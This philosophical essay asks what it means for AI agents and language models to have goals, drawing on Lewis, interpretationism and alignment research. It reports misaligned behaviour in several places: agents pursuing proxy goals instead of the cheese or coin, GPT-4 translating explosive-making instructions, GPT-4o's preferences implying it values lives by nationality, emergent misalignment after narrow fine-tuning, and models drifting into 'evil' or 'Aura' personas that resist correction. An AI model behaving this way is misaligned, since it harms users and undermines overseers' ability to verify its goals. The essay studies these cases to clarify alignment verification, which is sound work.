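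A method that philosophers use for vague words can make the idea precise. An interpretation of the agent is acceptable if it fits the facts and the principles of interpretation at least as well as any other. A claim about the agent's goal is true if it is true on all acceptable interpretations, and false if it is false on all of them. If it is true on some and false on others, there is no fact of the matter. This is the more cautious of Lewis's two options for interpretations that tie.

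Suppose a maze agent runs to the top-right corner whenever it can get there, wherever the cheese is. Its weights simply favour moves up and to the right, and nothing in it stands for the corner. Now someone builds mazes in which walls seal the corner off. In some of these the agent goes to the highest square it can reach, in some to the square furthest to the right, and in others to the square nearest the corner, with no pattern that would allow a short description. That leaves three interpretations, which are about equally simple and equally accurate:

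- *Nearest:* it wants to be as near the corner as possible.
- *Height first:* it wants to be as high up as possible and, at that height, as far to the right as possible.
- *Right first:* it wants to be as far to the right as possible and, in that column, as high up as possible.

| Claim about the agent | Nearest | Height first | Right first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It aims for the corner whenever it can get there | True | True | True | True |
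| It is after the cheese | False | False | False | False |
| It cares more about going up than about going right | False | True | False | No fact |

If the corner is open, it is the best reachable square on all three interpretations. The first claim is therefore true, even though no interpretation is best and nothing in the agent represents the corner. Even if the argument for indeterminacy is sound for this agent, it follows only that no description is uniquely right. The first claim still holds, and it is the one that would matter most to someone who had hoped the agent would fetch the cheese.

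On this method, "Its goal is one of these three" is true because it is true on every interpretation, even though there is no fact about which one. People who find this unacceptable can say instead that the agent has a less specific goal, "somewhere up and to the right", and that each of the three interpretations describes that goal as more exact than it is.

A more serious difficulty is deciding which interpretations to accept. Suppose we add a fourth, on which the agent wants the cheese and believes the cheese is always as near the corner as possible. The claim that the agent is after the cheese, which had been plainly false, would then be true on one interpretation and false on the others, so it would no longer have a definite truth value. A dispositionalist can exclude the fourth interpretation by requiring that beliefs respond to evidence. A representationalist can exclude it because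 nothing in the network tracks the cheese. But nothing in the network stands for the corner either, so a strict representationalist would also have to reject the other three interpretations and say that an agent that runs to the corner at every opportunity isn't aiming for it.

The agent from the beginning, which heads for the cheese in some mazes, for the corner in others, and wavers in the rest, is a harder case. Suppose "it wants the cheese but often goes wrong" fits its behavior as well as "it wants the corner but often goes wrong". Then it is true that the agent wants one or the other, and false that it wants the bottom-left corner, but there is no fact about whether it wants the cheese, which is what its designers needed to know.

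## Goals as causal roles

An agent may run to the corner whenever it can, even though no state in it represents the corner. A functionalist can still say that it wants the corner, provided that something inside it plays the causal role of a desire for the corner.

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explained the idea with a detective story. A detective announces to a room of people that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. Nobody has heard these names before, but everyone understands them because the story gives each one a role. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no one else, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

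Lewis proposed that words like "belief" and "desire" get their meanings in the same way. Here the story consists of platitudes about how perceptions, mental states and actions cause one another, and a desire is whatever state plays the part that these platitudes give to desires. Scientists can then discover which state that is, by a form of argument that Lewis had first used in *Argument for the Identity Theory*:

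- The desire for cheese is the state that plays causal role R. This is true by definition.
- A certain physical state plays role R. Researchers discover this.
- So the desire for cheese is that physical state.

Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes accounts of this general kind as identifying desire by its role, alongside belief, in producing action, and not by how it feels. The definition leaves open what the state is made of. Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, allows that it could be a pattern of neural activity, currents on a silicon chip or the state of a vast collection of beer cans, and that it could be one thing in humans and another in Martians. Two maze networks could therefore both want the cheese even if quite different internal states play that role in each.

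On this account, two systems with the same behavioural profile can have different goals. Block's lookup table always moves towards the cheese, but nothing in it combines with beliefs or persists when a route fails, so it doesn't want the cheese. Lewis also allows for someone who is totally and incurably paralysed but has a rich mental life. This person's desires are states that typically cause action in people, although they cause none in this case.

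Functionalism requires less internal structure than the representational account does. Lewis illustrates this with two suburbs of Melbourne. Someone can cut the sentence "Collingwood is east of Fitzroy" out of a page of sentences, but can't cut that fact alone out of a map, because any piece that shows it will also show other facts, such as that the suburbs are next to each other. If minds are like maps, Lewis thinks that "beliefs" is a "bogus plural", and that people have beliefs as they have the blues or the mumps. He therefore takes the basic unit to be a person's entire system of beliefs and desires, whose content is whatever makes best sense of the behaviour that this inner state tends to cause. A maze network could want the cheese in this way without having a separate part that was its desire for the cheese.

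This view has a drawback, which Lewis accepts. If minds are like maps, a single belief cannot play a causal role. The same should hold for a single desire. "It turned left because it wanted the cheese" would then mean that it turned left because of an overall state that, among other things, made the cheese something to reach.

### A role for the maze agent

Many everyday platitudes about desire concern speech or feelings, which a maze agent lacks. A simpler role could have four clauses. A state S of the agent is a desire to reach the cheese if:

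1. *Means:* together with the agent's beliefs about the maze, S causes moves that would lead to the cheese if those beliefs were true.
2. *Persistence:* when one route fails, S remains and causes the agent to try another.
3. *Subgoals:* when something else has to happen first, such as opening a door, S causes the agent to pursue that.
4. *Satisfaction:* once the agent believes that it has reached the cheese, S stops driving its moves.

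The first two clauses have a long history. Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024) describes mid-twentieth-century theories on which a system has a goal if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points and compensates for disturbances on the way. These theories had trouble with goals that a system never reaches. When a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out, its behaviour fits wanting a mouse and wanting a bird equally well. The obvious remedy is to consider what the cat *would* do if a mouse appeared, and the clauses for the maze agent need the same conditional reading. Tugby argues that the simplest theories of this kind still either face counterexamples or become empty. A functionalist can draw on more than the whole animal's behaviour, because the role also describes what an internal state causes.

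Each clause calls for a different intervention:

| Clause | What the experimenter does | What should happen if S plays the role |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Edits the agent's belief about where the cheese is, leaving S alone | The agent takes a sensible route to the new place |
| Persistence | Drops a wall across the route, then repeats the run with S suppressed once the wall is down | The agent finds another route only when S is active |
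| Subgoals | Locks the cheese behind a door, then repeats the run with the door open, and again with it locked but S suppressed | The agent fetches the key only when the door is locked and S is active |
| Satisfaction | Makes the agent believe that it is on the cheese's square when it isn't | The agent stops there |

An experimenter who can only observe the agent's behavior could still drop the wall or lock the door. Suppressing S, however, shows that S, rather than some other part of the network, is responsible for what the agent does next. A lookup table might respond perfectly to every wall and door, but it would have no S to suppress.

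The experiments on trained agents test parts of this role. When researchers forced a poor plan on the Sokoban network and then stopped editing, the network usually made a better one. Something in it therefore satisfies a version of the persistence clause, although nobody isolated the state responsible. The agent that kept collecting useless keys fits the subgoals clause poorly if its goal was to open chests. The satisfaction clause is harder to test fairly because games like these usually end when the agent reaches its target. The agent therefore doesn't learn what to do afterwards, and if it failed to stop, that might only be because the situation was unfamiliar.

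### What desires usually do

For systems that use language, philosophers have drawn up longer lists of the features of desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire starts with Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, find the thought of tea pleasant, and keep thinking about it until she has some. Tim Schroeder collected eight such features. Creatures that desire something tend to do what they believe will bring it about, to be pleased when it seems to have happened and displeased when it doesn't, to believe that it is good, to attend to reasons for having it, and to notice information that bears on it. They also tend to desire what is good, what they need to survive and reproduce, and pleasure instead of pain. On a *holistic* theory, a state is a desire if it has enough of these features. *What desires are, and are not* (2017) defends a similar view,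 that a state meeting all the criteria is a paradigm case of desire but no single criterion is necessary or sufficient.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, use Schroeder's list to defend the view that language models such as ChatGPT have desires. They say that they are not functionalists, and they treat the list as a source of possible objections instead of a definition. The objection they consider most closely is that a model can't feel pleasure and so can't desire anything. They give three replies:

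- People can want things without pleasure. Josh Dever wants to run another 50-kilometre race but takes no pleasure in seeming to have done so.
- Pleasure may just be a state that motivates action, in which case a model could have it.
- If desire really does require felt pleasure, then the evidence that models have desires is also evidence that they feel pleasure.

The first reply is enough for a holistic theory, which doesn't require any single feature. The second makes the list much easier to satisfy, because if any state that motivates action can count as pleasure, a network trained only on mazes might have it. The third will convince only people who already accept the other evidence for desires. A sceptic can instead infer from the absence of pleasure that there are no desires.

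The maze agent clearly has the first feature on the list and perhaps the one about noticing relevant information. It has no beliefs about what is good, and its survival doesn't depend on cheese. Whether it desires the cheese depends on how many features are enough, and the theory is vague about that by design.

### Would the agent adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a more exact test. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

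In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. There is ice on the floor, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose that the ice gets worse and the mouse slips to the wrong side with probability 0.75. Choosing left now gives it the 0.7 chance. A mouse that acts to get the cheese, and has had time to learn about the ice, will set off *away* from where the cheese probably is. A mouse that is merely in the habit of going right will not.

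Kenton and colleagues apply the same test to trained networks. Suppose someone rewires the maze game so that the "up" command moves the agent down. A network with frozen weights will generally keep giving the old commands, so they deny that the network is an agent. But if it had been trained in the rewired game, it would have learned different commands. They therefore count the network *together with its training process* as an agent. They treat thermostats the same way. A thermostat would not adapt if its heater started to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this.

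Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight into where simple agents get their goal-directedness. It is less useful for identifying a trained network's goal. If the cheese had been in the bottom-left corner of every training maze, training would have produced a network that went there, so the larger system adapts to the location of the cheese. The trained network may still run past the cheese to the top-right corner. Applying the test to the larger system would identify the cheese as the goal, which is correct for the training process but not for the network it produced.

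Cappelen and Dever's view of rule-following leads to a similar difficulty. They imagine a speaker who forms sentences using rough shortcuts, which a separate set of grammatical rules has corrected over time. They hold that the speaker follows those rules even if a brain scan would find only the shortcuts, and even if the corrections came from a linguist standing nearby. If goals worked the same way, an agent rewarded for reaching cheese would still be pursuing it while running past it, which is the same odd result that follows from letting selection in training determine goals.

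### Intended outcomes

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use a related idea to work out which results of an action an agent intends. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction is only a side effect.

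More exactly, suppose that an agent follows policy $\pi$ and could have followed $\hat{\pi}$. It intends an outcome $Y$ if $\hat{\pi}$ would have been at least as good for it with $Y$ held fixed as it would have been under $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y \text{ fixed}}]$$

Here $U$ is the agent's utility. $Y$ can be a set of outcomes, because someone may give to charity for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. No smaller set may satisfy the condition, which excludes side effects from $Y$.

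The definition can distinguish two agents that make the same moves in a training maze. Suppose the cheese is in the corner and an agent gets 1 for reaching its goal, minus 0.2 for the effort of running, so running is worth 0.8 and staying put is worth 0. A cheese-seeker that got the cheese without moving would get 1, so it intends to get the cheese. It also intends to be in the corner, as a means, because being there would bring it the cheese. A corner-seeker that got the cheese without moving would still get 0, so it intends to be in the corner but not to get the cheese.

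This calculation requires knowing the agent's utility and beliefs. Ward and colleagues also offer a version that uses only behaviour, in which an agent intends an outcome if it would change its policy once that outcome was fixed. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that acts optimally under every possible change to its environment and departs from its usual policy only when it would gain by doing so.

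They apply the behavioural version to CoinRun. The standard agent ignored even a coin placed directly in front of it, so they conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. They conclude that the agent trained with coins in varied places had intended to get it. They admit that they could not check every combination of outcomes, since even ten outcomes would give 1,023 combinations. The test also can't rule out that the standard agent wanted the coin but was wrong about where it was.

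Neither CoinRun agent's policy ever changes by Kenton and colleagues' standard, because both networks are frozen. Ward and colleagues, however, have to count a change in what the agent does as a change of policy. This implies that a thermostat intends to warm the room, because it leaves the heater off when the sun has already warmed the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition may cover a very broad range of systems.

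In their most awkward case, GPT-4, a language model from 2023, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions *in order that* the user would know how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have changed GPT-4's beliefs, by making it recognise what the instructions were for, or changed what drives its choice, by changing how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. One sentence in a prompt can cause both changes, so we can't tell which change occurred from the reply alone. An experimenter with access to the network could in principle change one without changing the other, as the test of the means clause requires.

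### When a state fits only part of the role

Lewis didn't expect any state to fit the platitudes perfectly. If the detective's story is right except that Y went to the attic at 11:37 rather than 11:17, Y is still Peacock. Lewis therefore required only that most of the platitudes be true, and that one candidate fit them closely enough and better than any other.

How strictly we apply the four clauses can affect which goal an agent has. The CoinRun agent that kept jumping against the right-hand wall did not stop when it reached the end of the level. If all four clauses have to hold, its goal wasn't to reach the end. It could still have been to keep moving right, because the agent can never finish doing that, so the satisfaction clause never applies. If three of the four are enough, both goals remain possible.

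Too many states can also fill a loosely specified role. Suppose the maze agent has to pass a certain junction on the way to the cheese. A state that makes it head for the junction may combine with its beliefs, survive a blocked path and switch off on arrival, and so satisfy three of the clauses for a desire to reach the junction. We would need a further clause to separate ends from means. We could test for the difference by putting the cheese next to the agent and seeing whether it still goes to the junction.

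Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise the same problem about belief. People sometimes *accept* a claim, that is, act on it without believing it. Acceptance guides action and has to be fairly consistent, so a state in a language model could meet the usual criteria for both. Philosophers tell the two apart by varying the stakes, which affect acceptance but not belief. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are too coarse to detect this difference. They also suspect that even perfect access to a model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient to establish whether it has desires, and that researchers need to observe its behaviour in many environments. A functionalist can agree that researchers need to observe many environments, since a causal role includes what a state would do in circumstances that haven't arisen.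 But researchers would still need internal evidence to identify the state, because behaviour alone cannot show which state causes it.

Sometimes different states each play part of a goal's causal role. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design for learning systems in which an *actor* chooses the action that a *critic* rates most highly, and the critic learns to predict the reward accurately. The system can be modelled in detail as two agents, neither of which has a high reward as its objective, or more coarsely as one agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate. A functionalist could similarly say that several states play the role together, provided that they work towards the same outcome. If one state steered the maze agent to the cheese and another let it stop only at the corner, the combination would not fit well with either a desire for the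 cheese or a desire for the corner.

In 1972 Lewis was inclined to say that when two candidates fit a role equally well, the name defined by that role refers to nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" refers to nothing because Mars has two moons. On this view, an agent with two equally good candidates for its goal has no goal. By 1994 he thought it might be better to say that the name is ambiguous between the candidates. It would then be unsettled which of the two states we mean by the agent's goal, but we could still assert anything that is true of both.

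### Choosing the role

Functionalism settles some cases that behaviour leaves open, but often the answer then depends on which causal role we choose, and that choice is itself open. For example, the two reward functions for the corridor lead to different behaviour only when someone changes the agent's discount factor. Both fit a role that leaves out the response to that change, but only one fits a role that includes it. The everyday platitudes about desire don't determine which role to use. An engineer who intends to adjust the discount factor has a good practical reason to choose the more detailed role, but that reason doesn't show that the word "goal" meant this all along.

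Kenton and colleagues' method involves a similar choice. They point out that the objective it identifies for an agent depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. In the example with the ice, the mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenter leaves out the cheese, the method will label the mouse's position as the objective.

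The choice need not be arbitrary, and once researchers have written a role down, they can test whether a state plays it. Lewis thought that when an everyday classification gives no definite answer, a subtler one will. There may be no definite answer to whether you love someone, but it can be definite that you are in an equivocal state that is hard to describe. The maze agent that runs sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner may be like this. Even if there is no fact about whether it wants the cheese, it could be definite that one of its states sends it to the cheese when the cheese is close to a fork in its path, persists when a route is blocked, and has no effect when the cheese is far away.

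## Language models whose aims change with the prompt

A maze agent has a single task, but a large language model can work on thousands at once with the same weights. Suppose a magazine publisher instructs a model to sell as many subscriptions as it can, a consumer group instructs the same model to help people cancel theirs, and a novelist asks it to write lines for a villain who wants to burn down the magazine's offices. In each conversation, the model pursues only the goal it has there. The conversations differ in their *prompt*, the text the model receives before it answers.

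We could say that the model has one goal throughout, to do what the prompt asks. This short description predicts a lot, so Dennett would probably count it as a real pattern. But models refuse some requests, and nobody can predict anything from the description without reading the prompt. We could instead say that there are three goals, but then it is unclear what has them. A person who wanted both to sell subscriptions and to get people to cancel would have to trade one aim off against the other, which the model never does.

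### What has the goal?

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan discusses systems that role-play a distribution of characters at once instead of a single fixed one. If the novelist asked for the villain's next line ten times, the villain might be vengeful in seven of the replies and remorseful in three. Both versions fit the conversation up to that point. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, point out that one could conclude from this that no individual is there at all, because the network is too unlike an agent and the characters are too fleeting. The villain would then want to burn down the offices only in the sense that Hamlet wants revenge.

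Developers now train their models towards one character. Beckmann and Butlin describe the *persona selection model*, an account that researchers at Anthropic published in 2026. On this account, a network that learns to predict text learns to work out what kind of person is writing it. Further training then makes the network usually write as a helpful assistant, without removing the other characters. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models sets out the character and values that this training aims for.

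If the training works, the villain is a role the assistant plays, and the assistant's own aims survive a change of prompt. There is some evidence for this. According to Beckmann and Butlin, an assistant role-playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model that researchers have pushed more deeply into the character does not. However, a laboratory's description of the character it wants does not prove that training produced that character, just as rewarding an agent for reaching cheese does not prove that the agent wants cheese.

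Philosophers have proposed several other things that might have a language model's goals:

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The design and weights that all the conversations share | It behaves too differently in different conversations |
| Physical instance | The hardware that runs the model | One conversation can use servers in several places, and one server handles many conversations |
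| Virtual instance | The model's activity in one conversation, on any hardware | Its character can change partway through |
| Thread | The whole conversation, even if the company switches models midway | A switch replaces every internal state |
| Instance-persona | The part of one conversation in which one character is active | A new character starts with the old one's memories |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms that produce one character in all of a model's conversations | Its separate conversations share no memories and may involve contradictory beliefs |

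In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to the thread. He says it has *quasi-desires*, meaning that we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with desires, whether or not the desires are real. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* recounts his comparison of the thread to the shopping cart on a retailer's website, which remains one cart even though many machines around the world maintain it.

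Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread, and illustrate why with the model that planned to end a line with "rabbit". Suppose the company switches to another model after the words "His hunger". The new model gets the text but none of the old model's internal states, and it may end the line with "habit". On the representational account, the intention to write "rabbit" is gone, although the conversation continues. A dispositionalist will see less change, because both models were disposed to complete the rhyme.

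The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects every candidate that lasts through a conversation. He thinks that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little to make a persisting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also looks up information it stored while processing earlier words. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction that follows 100 earlier *tokens* (words or parts of words) draws on 64,000 separate links to them. This shows that the connection is large, but not that it is the right kind. The rabbit example is better evidence, because the stored information there includes something like an intention.

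The two persona views matter most when a model changes character. Chalmers uses the name "Aura" for the seemingly conscious entity that some users believe they have brought out in a chatbot over many conversations. If an assistant gradually turns into Aura, we could say that one agent has changed its aims, much as the railway worker Phineas Gage changed character after an iron rod went through his brain. We could also say that one agent has replaced another. If the user loses the account, starts again and coaxes Aura back, it seems natural to call this the same Aura, but only the model-persona view implies that it is.

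None of these views changes any prediction about what the model will write next. Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no clearly correct answer. That would make it indeterminate what has the goal, but not what the goal is. Even if no fact settles whether the model or the conversation wants to sell subscriptions, it can still be true that something is trying to sell them.

### Fitting utilities to choices

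If a model has aims that don't come from the prompt, they should show up when the prompt gives it none. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models by describing two outcomes and asking which the model would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". The outcomes came from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked about each pair they used several times, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

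They then gave every outcome $x$ an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, which allows for inconsistent answers, and chose the values that best fitted this formula:

$$p_{xy} = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

Here $p_{xy}$ is the probability that the model picks $x$ over $y$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, a bicycle has an average utility of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84 percent of the time. If no set of average utilities and variances fits the answers well, the model's preferences are not coherent enough for a utility function to describe them.

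The fit improved as models got larger. Cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, made up less than 1 percent of the sampled triples in the largest models. If a model chose at random between the options in each pair, a quarter of the triples would be cycles. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results. They valued intermediate states roughly in proportion to what those states were likely to lead to, but this pattern disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues made the stated probabilities unrealistic. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

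Some of the utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny having any such preference if asked directly. The choices and any such denial are both part of its behavioural profile, so a dispositionalist can't dismiss either as a poor guide to the model's real preferences and has to look for the attribution that best fits both.

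These results are good evidence that the models' answers follow a pattern, but weaker evidence that the models have goals. Nearly all the data are statements of preference, and even the question about the fire requires only a verbal answer. Larger models also tend to have similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlap in the models' training text. A sceptic could therefore say that the rankings describe the training text rather than the models. But people also get many of their values from a shared culture, and those values are still their own.

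Averaging over both orders can hide how much a model's choices depend on the order. A model that always answers "A" will pick each outcome half the time, so the formula scores it as indifferent between them. Suppose another model picks the parrot every time it comes first and 40 percent of the time it comes second. The average is 70 percent, which looks like a mild preference for the parrot, but neither order produces that rate.

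*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises such measurements, focusing on attempts to measure whether models share a culture's values. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a warning that the format of the questions substantially affects what they measure. Mazeika and colleagues did find that larger models answered more consistently across variations of the same comparison. However, swapping two options is a small variation, and a forced choice never lets a model answer "neither".

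If a model's choice between two options reverses with the wording and no simple rule explains when, then on the dispositional account there may be no fact about which option it prefers. It could still have definite preferences between other options, for example preferring a pet parrot to a nuclear war if it chose the parrot in every wording.

### Are the dispositions stable enough?

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) give an interpretationist case for attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to language models. They judge such an attribution by how accurate its predictions are, how many situations it covers, and how easy it is to use. "The apple wants to fall" is easy to use, but it doesn't predict when the apple will want to. "The model predicts the next word" may be accurate, but it is hard to use to predict how the model will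 solve a maths problem. The hypothesis that the model understands the problem and is trying to answer it is much easier to use and mostly right.

For their most original evidence, they asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Nobody had used it for him before, so it is hard to see how it could refer to him if language models only pass on what people have written, as a library does. If the model intended to refer to Robespierre, that would explain how the name does so.

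Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that interpretationists have reason to think models have such intentions. They admit that models often contradict themselves, but point out that people's beliefs and desires don't explain everything people do either, such as shivering or making slips of the tongue. The comparison works only if the contradictions are exceptions. If small changes in a prompt's wording regularly changed what a model was trying to do, explaining its behavior by its aims would fail in just the cases where people needed the explanation.

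Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman address changes of prompt directly in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman attribute desires to the model's activity in a single conversation rather than to the whole model. On this view, each instance wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also has whatever goals its prompt specifies. This fits the two magazine conversations, which have the same general aims and differ only in the instruction. Beckmann and Butlin object that the view does not predict Aura, a character with different desires that can emerge even when nobody has asked for it. They think a theory with a few characters would predict more and still be easy to use.

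Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious, because they think the evidence about models' dispositions to act is inconclusive. One worry is that a model only produces text. They answer that a person who could act only by writing could still have desires, and that some models already control robots. They also cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A version of ChatGPT tended to propose more generous splits if it had already played the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that models can plan around other agents, but the change in offers could equally be a sign of unstable aims.

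Goldstein and Levinstein find coding agents more impressive because these divide a large task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. An interpretationist would naturally say that such an agent wants to give the user working software. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications: the user supplies the goal, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and several sources shape the agent's behaviour with no clear order of priority. The first seems the least serious, since an employee who starts a project because a manager asked for it can still want to finish it.

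Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to the view that models have desires, and they suggest two replies. One is that each session creates a new agent, so the agent that plays chess on Tuesday has no interest in the poetry the model wrote on Monday. This reply fits the magazine example but doesn't help if the aims change within a session.

The other reply is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, and that models contradict themselves because they sometimes say what they don't believe. This explanation risks fitting any behavior a model could show. An experimenter could test it with requests where pleasing the user conflicts with following the developers' rules. A model that refuses a harmful request from an insistent user does not appear to be trying to please that user.

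Smith and colleagues explain why such disputes are harder to settle for language models than for animals. An observer can usually assume an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and then infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. Many models also only produce text, so when a model contradicts itself, there may be no separate action to show which statement it believes.

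Agents with written memories are an easier case. In the simulated town, a program stores each agent's goals in a text file, so the goals stay the same from one call to the language model to the next. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have desires on a wide range of theories, including Fodor's theory and the dispositional account. They accept that a functionalist who requires agents to be organised internally like the human mind might disagree.

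A model's aims can drift over a long conversation when no file keeps them fixed. Christina Lu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly turned Qwen 3 32B's attention to its own experience during a conversation, and it moved step by step from the assistant towards a character like Aura. According to Beckmann and Butlin, other researchers found that once a conversation had pushed a model into an "evil" character, it was difficult to bring it back. The evil character's aims were then fairly stable, but they differed from the model's original ones. Both findings come from conversations designed to change the model, so they don't show how often its aims drift in ordinary work.

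Goldstein and Levinstein also mention but don't pursue the possibility that language models are so unlike familiar minds that there is no determinate fact about how our concepts apply to them. The magazine example gives this some support, since our concept of a goal developed for creatures with one body and one continuous life. But it doesn't follow that every claim about a model's goals is indeterminate. In the conversation with the publisher, the claim that something is trying to sell subscriptions is as clear as most claims about human salespeople.

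### Directions that change a model's character

Researchers have found internal states that shift a model's character across many unrelated tasks. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations when it was prompted to show a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, with its activations when it was prompted to suppress that trait. The difference is a direction in activation space, which they call a *persona vector*. Adding this vector to the model's activations makes the model show more of the trait, and subtracting it makes the model show less.

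Beckmann and Butlin connect these directions to *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour in general. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. When they then asked whom it would invite to dinner, it named Hitler. The training can't have taught the model what to say about dinner guests, so it must have made an existing pattern of behaviour easier to trigger. Other researchers trained models on bad medical advice and on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and these models shifted in nearly the same direction.

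A persona vector meets some of the conditions for a goal representation, because it carries information and changing it changes behaviour. But it doesn't seem to stand for any outcome, since deleting files and dining with Hitler don't lead to the same result. The vector is more like a bad temper, which may lead someone to slam doors and write rude letters but isn't a desire for those outcomes. An experimenter could look for a more general goal, such as harming people, by giving the altered model a choice between a friendly answer that would do harm and a nasty one that would do good. If it chose the harmful answer whatever the tone, the vector would look more like part of a goal.

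Gilg and colleagues looked for something closer to a desire. They had Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, choose which of two tasks to do, so they could infer its preferences from what it did and not just from what it said it preferred. They fitted utilities to these choices, much as Mazeika and colleagues had, and trained a probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated at 0.87 with the model's utilities. When they told the model in a prompt that it adored cheese, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese rose and the model chose those tasks more often.

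The probe's direction also affects the model's choices. When the researchers added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, the model's chance of choosing the first task rose from about 1 percent at the lowest setting to about 99 percent at the highest. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

The meaning of the probe's direction depends on the character the model is playing. The researchers trained the probe on the ordinary assistant, where it scored harmless tasks above harmful ones. When a prompt gave the model an evil character, the probe scored the harmful tasks higher. A similar probe on a separate program that only encodes text did not reverse, so the wording of the prompt alone probably doesn't explain the change. Adding the direction in open conversation made the evil character more evil but did not make the assistant evil.

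The direction therefore seems to register how much the current character favours an option, like a value in a Q-learning table. It plays part of a desire's causal role, since it helps determine which option the model takes, but whatever makes one character favour poems and another favour phishing emails must be somewhere else.

The evidence for a common scale of preference is also limited. The assistant's probe predicted the evil character's preferences with a correlation of only 0.24, although this was better than the −0.15 correlation between the two characters' own preferences. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted choices well, but adding its direction did not control them. A probe trained on that model's assistant was almost useless for predicting the preferences of a version the researchers had trained to be a sadist. Characters' preferences may be more separate in larger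 models, or the intervention may not suit Qwen's design.

A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin suggests how a character lasts through a conversation. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had become a character called Aura, then edited the information it had stored while processing its own earlier replies, leaving the text unchanged. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a "language model". The model's answer therefore depended on more than the words in the transcript.

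A functionalist could look for the aim of selling subscriptions in the same way, and the obvious candidate is the information the model stores while reading the publisher's instruction. An experimenter could replace it with what the model stores while reading the consumer group's instruction, leave the text unchanged, and see whether the model starts helping people cancel. If it did, and also found new ways to help them when the first one failed, the stored information would play much of the role of a desire. Because that information exists only in that conversation, a functionalist would then have a reason to attribute the goal to the conversation rather than to the network by itself.

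## What each account requires for verifying alignment

An inspector who certifies a system as aligned makes a claim that depends on what a goal is. For the maze agent, whose designers want it to reach the cheese, the three accounts lead to these certificates:

| Account | What "the agent is aligned" asserts | What would verify it | What would remain unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | It goes for the cheese in every possible maze | Runs in a sample of mazes | What it does in kinds of maze outside the sample |
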